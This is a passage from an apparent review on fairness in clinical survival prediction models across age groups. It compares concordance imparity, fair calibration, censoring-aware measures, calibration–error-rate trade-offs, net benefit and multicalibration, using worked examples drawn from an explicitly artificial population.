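These texts offer less support for the positive claim that fairness requires equal accuracy. The 2024 paper by Hu and Chen adds an example from outside medicine. If courts use predicted times until reoffending to decide on bail, we may want the predictions to be similarly accurate across races. But the paper does not explain at length why fairness requires this.

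One reason to prefer equal accuracy is that a prediction only helps patients if it is right. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 kidney patients below 65 and 1,000 above, and 100 in each group will soon need a specialist. The clinic refers the 100 patients with the highest scores in each group, which include 70 of the younger patients in need but only 30 of the older ones. So 70 older patients miss a referral they needed, compared with 30 younger ones. Equal accuracy addresses this gap directly. Equal predictions do not, because both groups already get the same number of referrals.

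A second reason is that an accuracy gap can reveal a fixable fault. Sonabend and colleagues found that the gap in concordance grew as they damaged one group's data. If a model does badly for older patients because its developers had poor data on them, better data could close the gap without making any prediction less accurate.

Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, give an example of what the worse-served group can gain. They trained two random survival forests, which average many decision trees. The second also tried to keep ranking accuracy similar across groups. On SUPPORT, the second forest raised the concordance index for women from 0.60 to 0.70 and lowered it for men from 0.80 to 0.79. Women's Brier score improved from 0.26 to 0.18, while men's worsened from 0.09 to 0.10. Most people would accept that exchange. However, the tests used gender and race, so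 they do not show that the same is possible for age.

The positive claim also has a problem that Hu and Chen do not discuss. In the artificial population, the ideal model has a Brier score of 0.172 for younger people and 0.233 for older people. If equal accuracy means equal Brier scores, the ideal model fails too. Whether similar accuracy is compatible with true predictions depends on the measure and on how large a difference in accuracy we tolerate.

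### Concordance imparity step by step

The accuracy measure that Hu and Chen cite in support of their position is Zhang and Weiss's concordance imparity. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Divide the patients into groups. For a continuous attribute such as age, an automatic rule can choose the cut-off, although it favours cut-offs at which the accuracy gap is small.
2. Take each patient in turn and compare them with every other patient, inside and outside their group.
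3. Skip pairs in which the data do not show who had the event first.
4. For each remaining pair, add one to the count of comparisons for the first patient's group. Add one to that group's count of correct comparisons if the model gave the higher risk score to the person who had the event first, or a half if the scores were tied. Special rules cover patients with identical times.
5. Divide the correct comparisons by all comparisons in each group. Zhang and Weiss call the result the concordance fraction.
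6. Take the largest difference between any two groups' fractions.

The six invented patients form 11 comparable pairs. Each pair counts once for each member, which makes 22 comparisons. Patients above 65 take part in 13 of these, and the model gets 9 right, a fraction of 0.69. Patients below 65 take part in 9, and the model gets 7 right, or 0.78. The concordance imparity is therefore 0.09. Pairs of one older and one younger patient contribute to both fractions, which makes the measure harder to interpret.

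For the ideal model in the artificial population, the measure gives the result that Hu and Chen would want. Everyone in a group has the same risk score, so comparisons within a group are ties and count as a half. In comparisons between groups, the older person dies first 80% of the time. If the groups are equally large and there is no censoring, each group has a fraction of about 0.65, so the imparity is zero even though the model gives the two groups very different predictions.

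But the model that predicts 0.573 for everyone also passes. All its comparisons are ties, so both groups have a fraction of 0.5, and the imparity is again zero. Equal accuracy by this measure therefore doesn't rule out equal predictions, or even useless ones, so it has to be paired with a requirement that the model be accurate. Hu and Chen do this in their experiments by keeping Keya and colleagues' 5% limit on lost concordance and choosing the model with the lowest imparity within it.

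Their results on FLC, with patients split at age 65, show how strongly the two kinds of measure can disagree. The ordinary Cox model was very unfair to an age group by Keya and colleagues' group measure, with a gap of 3.03, but its concordance imparity was only 0.5 percentage points, so by that measure there was almost nothing to correct.

Hu and Chen's training method, which concentrates on the patients with the largest errors, cut the imparity further, to 0.05 points. But it also reduced the gap in predictions to 0.47, compared with 1.18 under the parity penalty, and the highest average hazard among the subgroups fell to about twice the lowest. A method designed for similar accuracy thus brought the age groups' predictions closer together than a method designed for similar predictions. This does not refute their argument, since equal accuracy does not require similar predictions, but it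 shows that low imparity does not guarantee that a model keeps the true differences between ages.

For gender and race, reducing either the gap in predictions or the gap in accuracy often reduces the other. When Zhang and Weiss applied Keya and colleagues' group penalty to a Cox model, concordance imparity fell on all four of their datasets. The gender imparity on SUPPORT fell from 17.5 to 13.1 points. But the size of these gaps is uncertain. Hu and Chen found a gender imparity of only 1.4 points for an ordinary Cox model on SUPPORT. Their model ranked patients much less accurately overall, with a concordance index of 0.60 against Zhang and Weiss's 0.74, so the two groups probably prepared the data differently.

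### Fair calibration step by step

Concordance imparity ignores the predicted probabilities themselves, so Zhang and Weiss propose a second test, fair calibration. It works at one chosen time, such as five years:

1. Sort the patients in each group by predicted survival and divide them into ten equal bins.
2. In each bin, compare the average prediction with the observed survival. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates observed survival when some patients have left the study, by multiplying together the shares who survived each successive time of death.
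3. Combine the differences into one number per group, the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, and test whether it is larger than chance would explain.
4. If every group passes, with a p-value of at least 0.05, call the model fairly calibrated.
5. If some group fails, test whether the errors follow the same pattern in each pair of groups. If this test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) gives a p-value above 0.5 for every pair, the model still counts as fairly calibrated. Otherwise its calibration is biased.

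The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic for a group is

HL = Σ over bins of n (KM − p̄)² / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

where n is the number of patients in the bin, KM the observed survival and p̄ the average prediction.

Fair calibration distinguishes the two models, which concordance imparity did not. The ideal model's predictions match observed survival in both groups, apart from chance variation, so it should usually pass. The shared prediction of 0.573 is too low for the younger group and too high for the older. In a group of 1,000, this error adds about 172 to the statistic. The usual cut-off with ten bins is between 15 and 19, so the shared prediction fails in both groups. The errors have opposite signs, so the second test should not change this result.

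Small groups can pass the test with badly wrong predictions, because the same error would add only about 9 to the statistic in a group of 50. A study may include few patients above 85, for example, and a pass would then be weak evidence that the model serves them well. The second test also allows a model to be wrong in the same way for everyone, which shows why equal accuracy alone is not enough.

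### Adding outcomes without measuring accuracy

Rahman and Purushotham also wanted a fairness measure that accounts for what happened to patients. Hu and Chen say the pair revised Keya and colleagues' definitions to include observed times and censoring. Two of the pair's four measures, individual fairness and equal group averages, are familiar ones rewritten in terms of survival probabilities so that they apply to any survival model. The other two are new and concern censoring.

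They worry that censoring can distort predictions when it affects one group more than another. To demonstrate this, they used data on breast cancer patients from SEER, an American cancer registry, and changed some White patients' recorded deaths to censored observations with shortened follow-up. An ordinary neural network that had predicted similar survival for all groups then predicted higher survival for White patients.

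The remedy is to compare patients who left the study with similar patients who died. The group version is

F_CG(t) = 1/(N_c N_u) × Σ over groups, Σ over pairs (i, j) of max(0, |S(t|xᵢ) − S(t|xⱼ)| − α D(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Patients i and j belong to the same group, and i left the study at or before the time j died. N_c and N_u are the numbers of censored and uncensored patients. D measures how different the two patients are, and the constant α limits how much their predictions may differ per unit of D.

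Among the six invented patients, B left the study after three years, and D and E, who are also below 65, died later. Their predicted 5-year survival differs from B's by 0.08 and 0.09. If the permitted difference is 0.05 for each pair, the excess is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. Dividing by the 2 × 4 possible pairs gives a score of about 0.009. The older group adds nothing to the score because patient F left the study after both deaths in that group.

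The example shows that this measure has little to do with equal accuracy. It uses the outcomes only to choose the pairs, not to test the predictions, and it doesn't compare older patients with younger ones. If the model predicted 0.573 for everybody, all the differences would be zero and so would the score, which is the best possible result. The score would also be zero if nobody left the study, whatever the model predicted. Hu and Chen point out that a large enough constant can also make the score zero. In the example, doubling the permitted difference to 0.10 would do so.

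The problem appears in Rahman and Purushotham's own results. On FLC, one of their models had the best group score of the ten compared, 0.006 against 0.016 for an ordinary Cox model. But its Brier score was 0.462, against 0.149 for the Cox model, and much worse than predicting 50% for everyone. A hospital that chose this model for its group score would give patients of every age very poor probabilities. The measure may still be useful for its original purpose of detecting distortion from uneven censoring, but it cannot support the positive claim.

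### Reporting accuracy by subgroup

Rahman and Purushotham (2025), in *Fair Federated Survival Analysis*, train a shared model for several organisations that keep their own patient data. They use the concordance index to set the weight of each organisation's version of the model, aiming to make performance more even across organisations rather than age groups.

Outside research on fairness measures, the idea has spread mainly as a duty to report performance by subgroup. TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for studies of clinical prediction models by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), recommends that researchers report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. It also recommends that they describe and justify anything they did to make the model fair. It does not require subgroup results to be equal or limit how much they can differ.

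In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly recommends that manufacturers analyse how well a device works in subgroups, including by age. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, but it shows them what FDA reviewers expect.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it is a law. For high-risk systems, the technical documentation must state how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used. The instructions for use must also report performance for these groups where appropriate. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

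These documents support a modest version of the positive claim, that doctors and patients should know if a model works less well for people of a certain age. They leave the developer to choose the accuracy measure and the age bands, and both choices can hide a problem. For example, average accuracy could be good across a single band for everyone above 65 even if the model fails people above 85. Hu and Chen similarly note that, in training, there is no obvious best way to divide age into bins.

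## The case for calibrated predictions and fair decisions

Developers who report accuracy by age will usually find a gap, but some researchers think this gap is often not a fault. Instead of equal predictions or equal accuracy, they want predictions to be calibrated within each age group, so that a predicted risk means the same at 50 as at 80. They judge fairness by the decisions doctors make with those predictions.

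Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why it matters that a score means the same thing in each group. Suppose a score of 30% corresponds to a true risk of 20% in younger patients and 40% in older ones. A doctor who knows this has good reason to treat two patients with the same score differently. Calibration within each group removes that reason. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) adds that calibration by group, unlike most fairness measures for risk scores, doesn't depend on any later decision. A hospital can therefore check it even if its doctors use the score only as background information.

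### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The following example uses 1,000 people in each age group, with death rates close to those in the artificial population. A model sorts them into two levels of five-year risk, 10% and 70%, and is calibrated in both groups.

| | Below 65 | Above 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Given a 70% risk | 200, of whom 140 die | 900, of whom 630 die |
| Given a 10% risk | 800, of whom 80 die | 100, of whom 10 die |
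| All deaths | 220 | 640 |
| Missed deaths (rated 10%) | 80 of 220, or 36% | 10 of 640, or 2% |
| False alarms (survivors rated 70%) | 60 of 780, or 8% | 270 of 360, or 75% |

A given score corresponds to the same risk of death in both groups, but the error rates differ widely. The model misses over a third of the deaths among younger people and wrongly flags three-quarters of the older survivors as likely to die.

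Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this is a matter of arithmetic. The paper concerns a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists had found that its false alarms were more common among Black defendants, and its makers replied that a high score meant the same for both races. Both findings were correct. For any yes-or-no warning,

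FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group who have the event, FPR is the false-alarm rate, FNR is the share of events that the model misses, and PPV is the share of warnings that are correct. In the example, PPV is 0.7 in both groups. The first factor is 0.28 for the younger group and 1.78 for the older. If the model also missed the same share of deaths in each group, the older group's false-alarm rate would have to be 6.3 times as high.

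A model can have equal error rates in both age groups if its warning can correspond to a different risk of death in each. Suppose a different model misses 20% of deaths and raises false alarms for 20% of survivors in both groups. It then warns 332 younger people, of whom 53% die, and 584 older people, of whom 88% die. Among the people it doesn't warn, 7% of the younger and 31% of the older die. A "low risk" result should therefore reassure an older patient much less than a younger one.

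Kleinberg and colleagues prove a more general result that needs no cut-off between high and low risk. They ask for three things:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the event receive the same average score in each group.
- People who don't have the event also receive the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have the same event rate or the model predicts every outcome perfectly. Let y be the average score of those who die and x the average score of those who survive. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its death rate p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). In the example, this gives x = 0.28(1 − y) for the younger group and x = 1.78(1 − y) for the older. If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues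 also prove that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal event rates or nearly perfect prediction, so relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much when 22% of one group die and 64% of the other.

The theorems show that calibration conflicts with separation, which requires equal error rates and average scores across groups among people with the same outcome. Calibration is still compatible with some other versions of equal accuracy. In the artificial population, for example, the ideal model is calibrated and has a concordance imparity of zero.

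### Starting treatment at a fixed risk

On the third view, if calibration and equal error rates conflict, the choice between them should depend on what happens to patients. Suppose treating a person who would otherwise die gives 7 units of benefit, and treating a person who would have survived anyway does 3 units of harm. Treatment is then worthwhile if 7 × risk is greater than 3 × (1 − risk), which is true at any risk above 30%. This threshold applies to every age group if the benefits and harms do not vary with age.

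With the calibrated two-level model, doctors would treat the 200 younger and 900 older people with a 70% risk. The model would miss 36% of deaths in the younger group and 2% in the older group. If a regulator required these shares to be equal, the service could lower the younger group's share to 2% by also treating about 766 younger people whose risk is only 10%, but the treatment would do them more harm than good on average. Or it could raise the older group's share to 36% by withholding treatment from about 318 older people with a 70% risk. Either change makes one group worse off without helping the other, and the false-alarm rates would still differ.

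Doctors do use fixed thresholds. American guidelines on preventing heart attacks and strokes recommend considering statins, which lower cholesterol, when a person's ten-year risk reaches 7.5%, and more intensive treatment above 20%. *The Meaning of Thresholds* (Foryciarz, 2021), a supplement to a study of these guidelines, explains how the guideline committee arrived at 7.5%. The committee compared the number of people treated for each heart attack or stroke prevented with the number treated for each extra case of diabetes caused. At 7.5%, the heart attacks and strokes prevented outnumbered the extra cases of diabetes. If the committee had counted one heart attack or stroke as equal to one case of diabetes, the threshold would have been about 2.5% for moderate doses and 6% for high doses. The 7.5% threshold therefore reflects expert judgement, and it also depends on the assumption that statins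 reduce risk by a similar proportion in all groups.

The study compared versions of a risk model on data from 25,619 people aged 40 to 79, in four groups by race and sex. Adding a penalty for unequal error rates to one version reduced the spread in false-alarm rates at the 7.5% threshold from 0.094 to 0.054 and hardly affected the overall ranking of patients. But its predictions no longer matched actual risk at the guideline thresholds. People with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 44%, so many patients who qualified for intensive treatment would have missed it. At the lower threshold the model overestimated risk, predicting 7.5% when the actual figure was about 4%.

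Recalibrating each group separately worked better at 7.5%. It removed almost all of the overall error there but widened the differences in error rates. At 20%, it made calibration worse for some groups, probably because few people had such a high risk. A small group may also have too little data for calibration.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, ran a much larger test on the insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75. They measured the value of decisions by net benefit, which in its simplest form is

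net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients and t the threshold. At 7.5% the last factor is 0.081, so treating one person who would have had an event makes up for treating about 12 who would not. For statins they used a version based on the expected reduction in risk, which they estimated at 27.5%. A person with a 20% risk would then avoid 5.5 percentage points of it, and a person at 7.5% about 2.

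They compared ordinary training on all patients with three alternatives: separate models for each group, penalties for unequal accuracy, and training that focuses on the worst-served group, which is related to Hu and Chen's method. The groups were defined by race, ethnicity, sex and other illnesses. After they adjusted the threshold for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training did. Some alternatives did better without the adjustment, but only because they were better calibrated at that threshold.

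Pfohl and colleagues also tried penalties for unequal error rates. A mild penalty slightly improved calibration, but a strong one pushed everyone's predictions towards the average and reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the loss, but the error rates then differed at least as much as they had without the penalty, so the conflict described by the theorems also appeared in real data.

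These results are strong evidence against equalising error rates in decisions like this one, but only if the recorded outcomes are equally reliable in each group and there is room for everyone above the threshold. In the earlier nursing-home example, a model was perfectly calibrated to records that understated one group's need, and the threshold argument does not address this error. When supply is short, as with donor livers, groups can lose different amounts of benefit even though the scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same.

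The remaining condition, that a given risk justifies the same treatment in every group, is the one least likely to hold across age groups. An 80-year-old may have more side effects from a statin than a 50-year-old, or may die of something else before it helps. That could justify a different treatment threshold for older patients, but not a change to their predicted risk. Neither study compared age groups, so the evidence for age is indirect.

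### When a gap in accuracy is no fault

In the artificial population, even the ideal model had a worse Brier score for older people. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, drew causal diagrams of six ways in which groups can differ. For example, older patients may have worse kidneys but face the same risk as younger patients with equally bad kidneys, or they may face a higher risk even when every measured characteristic is the same. The best possible model's performance can differ between groups in all six cases.

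They recommend comparing people with the same risk before calling a gap unfair. In the two-level example, the Brier score is worse above 65 (0.198) than below (0.114) only because more older people have a 70% risk, and their outcomes are harder to predict than those of people with a 10% risk. In both groups, the score averages 0.21 at a 70% risk and 0.09 at a 10% risk. If we reweight the younger group so that 90% of it has the higher risk, as in the older group, its score also becomes 0.198.

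The same reweighting can use patients' characteristics instead of their predicted risks. Pfohl and colleagues tested both versions in simulations, where the results largely matched the theory. They also tested them on American census data, using models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups for income, but generally not for insurance. Adding each person's group as an input to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

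Comparing people with the same characteristics across age groups doesn't work when age is one of those characteristics, because nobody below 65 has the same age as anybody above it. People with the same predicted risk can still be compared, but that amounts to a test of calibration and misses the same problems. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can pass this test. They also assume representative data and correctly recorded outcomes. Their paper shows that an accuracy gap does not prove unfairness, but not that any particular gap is harmless.

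### Calibration in many subgroups at once

A model can be calibrated for patients above and below 65 and still make large errors within each group. If it gives everyone above 65 a risk of 40%, and the true risk is 25% for half of them and 55% for the rest, the model is calibrated for the group as a whole.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends the requirement to many overlapping subgroups. For each subgroup and each level of predicted risk, the average prediction must be within a small number α of the true risk. The subgroups can be any that a simple algorithm can find in the data, so nobody has to list them in advance.

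In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to two established scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations, a heart-risk score used in the statin guidelines, and FRAX, which predicts fractures. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, the study covered more than a million patients for each score. Its subgroups combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and each had at least 5,000 members. The correction reduced the variance in calibration between subgroups by 98.8% for the heart score and about 95% for the fracture score, without harming the ranking of patients. They checked this on the 30% of patients held out of the correction, but those patients came from the same Israeli health organisation as the rest.

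Both scores predict risk at a single time, ten years ahead. Becker (2021), in *Multicalibration in Survival Analysis*, a master's thesis, extended the method to whole survival curves. It needs only the original model's predictions and a separate validation dataset:

1. For each patient, subtract the outcome from the predicted probability at many points in time, with the usual weights for censoring, and average the differences.
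2. Train a simple model to predict these errors from the patients' characteristics.
3. If it can't predict them better than the tolerance α allows, stop.
4. Otherwise, multiply each patient's curve by exp(−η c), where c is the predicted error and η sets the size of the step.
5. Keep the probabilities between 0 and 1, make sure that no curve rises over time, and repeat.

Suppose the original model predicts a 5-year survival of 0.573 for everyone in the artificial population. The true values are 0.779 for younger people and 0.368 for older people, so the errors are −0.206 and 0.205. A simple model with access to age will detect these errors. With η = 1, one round changes the predictions to 0.70 and 0.47, and a second changes them to 0.76 and 0.42.

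Becker tested the method on a Cox model and a random survival forest. The table shows average results over five runs for the three medical datasets, one of which covers kidney transplants. The subgroups combine sex with age above or below 65 in the FLC dataset, and sex with race in the other two. The Brier scores are averaged over time and subgroups.

| Dataset | Model | Brier score before | Brier score after | Concordance before | Concordance after |
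|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC | Cox | 0.193 | 0.141 | 0.787 | 0.783 |
| FLC | Forest | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.804 | 0.776 |
| SUPPORT | Cox | 0.284 | 0.201 | 0.756 | 0.713 |
| SUPPORT | Forest | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.726 | 0.732 |
| Kidney transplant | Cox | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.650 | 0.601 |
| Kidney transplant | Forest | 0.147 | 0.163 | 0.659 | 0.626 |

The correction helped the Cox model, whose probabilities were poor to begin with, and slightly harmed the forest. Becker suspects that the method overfitted the small validation sets. Concordance fell in five of the six cases. The uncorrected forest also had a better Brier score than the corrected Cox model on every dataset, so a hospital that could choose its model would have gained more by switching to the forest than by correcting the Cox model. Because the Brier score mixes calibration with ranking, we cannot tell from these figures how much calibration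 itself improved.

Recalibrating a model can also hide why it was miscalibrated. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust a model for a group without asking what caused the error. Its examples include the Framingham heart model, which overestimated risk for Japanese American and Hispanic men and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. Researchers replaced the model's average risk factors and event rates with local ones and did not discuss the cause. If a model underestimates older patients' risk of death because it lacks a measure of frailty, raising all their predicted risks will correct the average, but frail and robust patients of the same age will still get the same prediction.

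### Calibrated but uninformative

Defenders of equal accuracy can base their best reply on this weakness. In the two-level example, the younger group could keep its predicted risks of 10% and 70% while the model gives all 1,000 older people the same risk of 64%. Since 640 of them die, the model is still calibrated in both groups. But each older person's predicted risk is just the group's death rate, so concordance within that group is 0.5, no better than chance.

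A model that ignores useful information can lead to worse treatment decisions. If it gives every older person a 64% risk of death and the treatment threshold is 30%, doctors would treat all of them. Suppose a model that included a blood test could divide every 1,000 older people into 600 with a risk of 95% and 400 with a risk of 17.5%. The overall death rate is still 64%, but the 400 could avoid a treatment that would probably do them more harm than good. Net benefit per 1,000 older people would rise from 486 to 557, even though both models would be perfectly calibrated.

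Damaged data can have the same effect, which may explain why D-calibration did not reliably detect the damage in the experiment by Sonabend and colleagues. A model that can learn nothing useful about a group may predict the group's average for every member, which is calibrated.

The leading advocates of calibration accept this point. Becker suggests judging survival models by more than calibration, and Pfohl and colleagues wrote in the statin study that calibration misses differences in how well a model separates patients by risk. They ask for calibrated models that also predict outcomes as well as possible for each group. The disagreement is therefore about whether to compare an age group's accuracy with the other group's, as defenders of equal accuracy do, or with the best that anyone could achieve for the same patients, as supporters of the third view do.

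The second comparison fits the purpose better because it doesn't penalize a model for uncertainty that nobody can remove. But it is much harder to make. In the example we know that the blood test exists, whereas a hospital with a weak model for its older patients may not know what information the model lacks. A gap in accuracy is easy to measure and gives the hospital a reason to look for that information. The gap also matters to patients because, as *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* points out, unequal performance can lead to unequal outcomes whether it comes from biology or from biased data.

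## Why accuracy measures disagree about which age group is served worse

When a hospital compares a model's accuracy across age groups, its choice of accuracy measure can determine which group appears to be served worse, even if the model makes no avoidable errors. The artificial population shows this clearly because its ideal model uses each age group's true survival curve, so no model could do better with the same information.

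### One ideal model, several verdicts

Suppose the ideal model has to give each patient a single survival time. Predicting each age group's median keeps the average error smallest, so the model predicts 13.9 years for everyone below 65 and 3.5 years for everyone above. The table shows its expected error by seven measures. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Below 65 | Above 65 | Looks worse served |
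|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, in years | 13.9 | 3.5 | Younger |
| Mean absolute error of the logarithm of survival time | 0.97 | 0.97 | Neither |
| Brier score at 5 years | 0.172 | 0.233 | Older |
| Brier score at 6.4 years | 0.200 | 0.200 | Neither |
| Brier score at 20 years | 0.233 | 0.018 | Younger |
| Brier score averaged over the first 10 years | 0.155 | 0.187 | Older |
| Brier score averaged over the first 20 years | 0.200 | 0.120 | Younger |

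The younger group has the larger error in years because its survival times are more spread out. In an exponential distribution with mean μ, the median is μ ln 2, and the average distance from the median is also μ ln 2. A group that lives four times as long on average therefore has four times the error. Whether the younger group is served worse depends on whether errors matter in years or as proportions of survival time. An error of 3.5 years is large for someone who will probably live about that long. On a logarithmic scale, which measures errors as proportions, the typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about 2.6 in both groups.

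Which age group has the worse Brier score depends on the time horizon. If the true probability of survival is p, even an ideal model has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is highest, and therefore worst, when p is 50%. At five years the older group's survival is 37%, closer to 50% than the younger group's 78%. At 20 years, 98% of the older group have died, so their outcomes are easy to predict, while the younger group's survival has fallen to 37%. Researchers often average the score over the whole follow-up, but the result then depends on the length of the study. In this population, older people would appear worse served in a ten-year study, and younger people would in a 20-year study.

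Another option is to report how much a model improves on a simple baseline. Sonabend and colleagues do this for scores such as the Brier score, using the formula 1 − (model's score / baseline's score), where the baseline predicts an average survival curve. If that curve is averaged over the whole artificial population, the ideal model improves the 5-year score by 20% for the younger group and 15% for the older. If each group has its own average curve, the improvement is zero in both groups, because the ideal model has no information about people beyond their age group. The second baseline is more useful for comparing ages, since any improvement on it must come from information about individuals. It cannot show whether a low improvement means that better predictions are impossible or that the developers missed something.

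A hospital can also calculate how large a gap in Brier scores to expect between age groups. If a model's predicted probabilities are correct, its Brier score in each group should be close to the group's average of p(1 − p), where p is each patient's predicted probability. A gap of the expected size is not evidence that the probabilities are wrong, but a score well above its expected value suggests that the model is miscalibrated for that group.

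### What concordance imparity counts

Ranking measures ignore the size of errors and need no time horizon, but the result of one such measure, concordance imparity, depends on how many people are in each group.

In *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty*, Zhang and Weiss (2021) describe a group's concordance fraction as based on the group's own members, but their formula also counts pairs of a group member and someone from another group. Wang and colleagues write that the measure shows whether a model separates risk equally well within each group, which would be true only if both patients in every pair came from the same group.

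Suppose a model orders 70% of pairs correctly when both patients are below 65 and 50% when both are above, so its ranking of older patients is no better than chance. When one patient is from each group, it orders 80% correctly. If nobody leaves the study, the two concordance fractions are

fraction for the younger = (share younger) × 0.7 + (share older) × 0.8

fraction for the older = (share older) × 0.5 + (share younger) × 0.8

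| Share of patients below 65 | Fraction, younger | Fraction, older | Concordance imparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.710 | 0.770 | 0.06 |

When the groups are the same size, the imparity is 0.10, half the true difference of 0.20 in how well the model ranks people within each group. The mixed pairs count towards both fractions, which brings the fractions closer together. When three-quarters of the patients are younger, the imparity is zero and the model seems perfectly fair. When 90% are younger, the older group appears better served, because most of its comparisons are with younger people and the model gets most of those right.

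Hu and Chen found an imparity of only 0.5 percentage points between the age groups for an ordinary Cox model on the FLC data. This does not establish that the model ranked older people among themselves as well as it ranked younger people among themselves. Reporting concordance separately for pairs within each age group and pairs across groups would show whether it did.

### Pairs of one younger and one older patient

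The group-conditional concordance index by Wang and colleagues keeps the kinds of pair apart. For groups a and b, it is

C(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, i in group a, j in group b)

where R is the risk score and T the survival time. In words, it is the probability that the model gives the higher risk to a member of group a who has the event before a member of group b. If a and b are the same group, this is within-group concordance. If they differ, C(a, b) and C(b, a) are the two cross-group figures.

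The overall concordance index is a weighted average of these four figures, so it can hide a failure in one of them, as the artificial population shows. Both people are younger in a quarter of its pairs and older in another quarter. An older person dies before a younger one in 40% of pairs, and the younger person dies first in the other 10%. The ideal model's overall index is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.65. The model misorders every pair in which the younger person dies first, but these pairs are too few to lower the index much.

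Wang and colleagues tested the measure by sex. They fitted Cox models to the FLC data and evaluated the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations on the health records of about 20,000 patients. PREVENT predicts cardiovascular disease with separate equations for men and women.

| Model and outcome | Both men | Both women | Man had the event first | Woman had the event first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
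| FLC, death, sex included | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.426 |
| FLC, death, sex left out | 0.601 | 0.669 | 0.641 | 0.628 |
| PREVENT, all cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| PREVENT, heart failure only | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 |

On the FLC data, the model that included sex ranked women against other women more accurately than it ranked men against other men. But when a woman died before a man, it gave her the higher risk only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If doctors used this model to decide who gets preventive care first, women would often wait behind men who needed it less urgently. Leaving out sex almost closed the gap in comparisons between women and men, and barely changed accuracy within each sex.

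The size of the FLC gap may partly reflect a weak model. Other researchers reach an overall index of about 0.80 on these data, but most of the figures in the first row are far too low to be consistent with that. When a model can hardly distinguish between members of the same group, even a small difference between the groups' average scores determines how most mixed pairs are ranked.

Leaving out sex also stopped working when other inputs revealed it. For every woman in the data, Wang and colleagues added 1 to one light chain measurement and subtracted 1 from the other. The model without sex then scored 0.775 in pairs where the man died first and 0.465 in pairs where the woman did. Leaving age out of a clinical model would probably have the same weakness, because many test results change with age.

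PREVENT shows a milder version of the pattern. Its within-group concordance is higher for women, but a woman who has the event before a man is less likely to get the higher risk score than a man who has it before a woman. Wang and colleagues do not consider this difference substantial. They found a larger one between Black and White patients in models of stroke risk. A Cox model ranked pairs of one Black and one White patient correctly 83% of the time when the Black patient had the stroke first and 62% when the White patient did.

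### Why equal cross-group ranking fails for age

Adding the same amount to every risk score in group a changes the balance between the two cross-group figures. It moves members of a up relative to group b, while the order within each group stays the same. The model then correctly ranks more of the cross-group pairs in which the member of a has the event first, and fewer of those in which the member of b does. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for this trade-off, assuming log-normal survival times, and simulations of 500 people closely matched it.

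The ideal model in the artificial population gives everyone above 65 a higher risk score than everyone below, so it is right whenever the older person dies first and wrong whenever the younger one does. The cross-group figures are therefore 1 and 0, and reversing the scores would make them 0 and 1. The model has no information to distinguish people within an age group, so the only way to make the figures equal without adding random noise is to give everyone the same score. That would make predictions equal across age groups, which Hu and Chen reject as a goal.

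A model with more information has less extreme figures, but they still differ. Suppose a blood test divides each age group into two equal halves. The hazards of death are 0.02 and 0.12 a year for the younger halves, and 0.08 and 0.32 for the older halves. A model that knows all four hazards ranks people as follows:

| Older person's hazard | Younger person's hazard | Chance that the older dies first | Higher risk score |
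|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 80% | Older |
| 0.08 | 0.12 | 40% | Younger |
| 0.32 | 0.02 | 94% | Older |
| 0.32 | 0.12 | 73% | Older |

This model correctly orders 86% of pairs in which the older person dies first and 53% of those in which the younger person does. No model using age and the blood test could rank these people better. If the model used only whether the test result was good or bad, the figures would be 59% and 74%, counting ties as half. The gap would then favour younger people, and the share of mixed pairs in the right order would fall from 77% to 64%.

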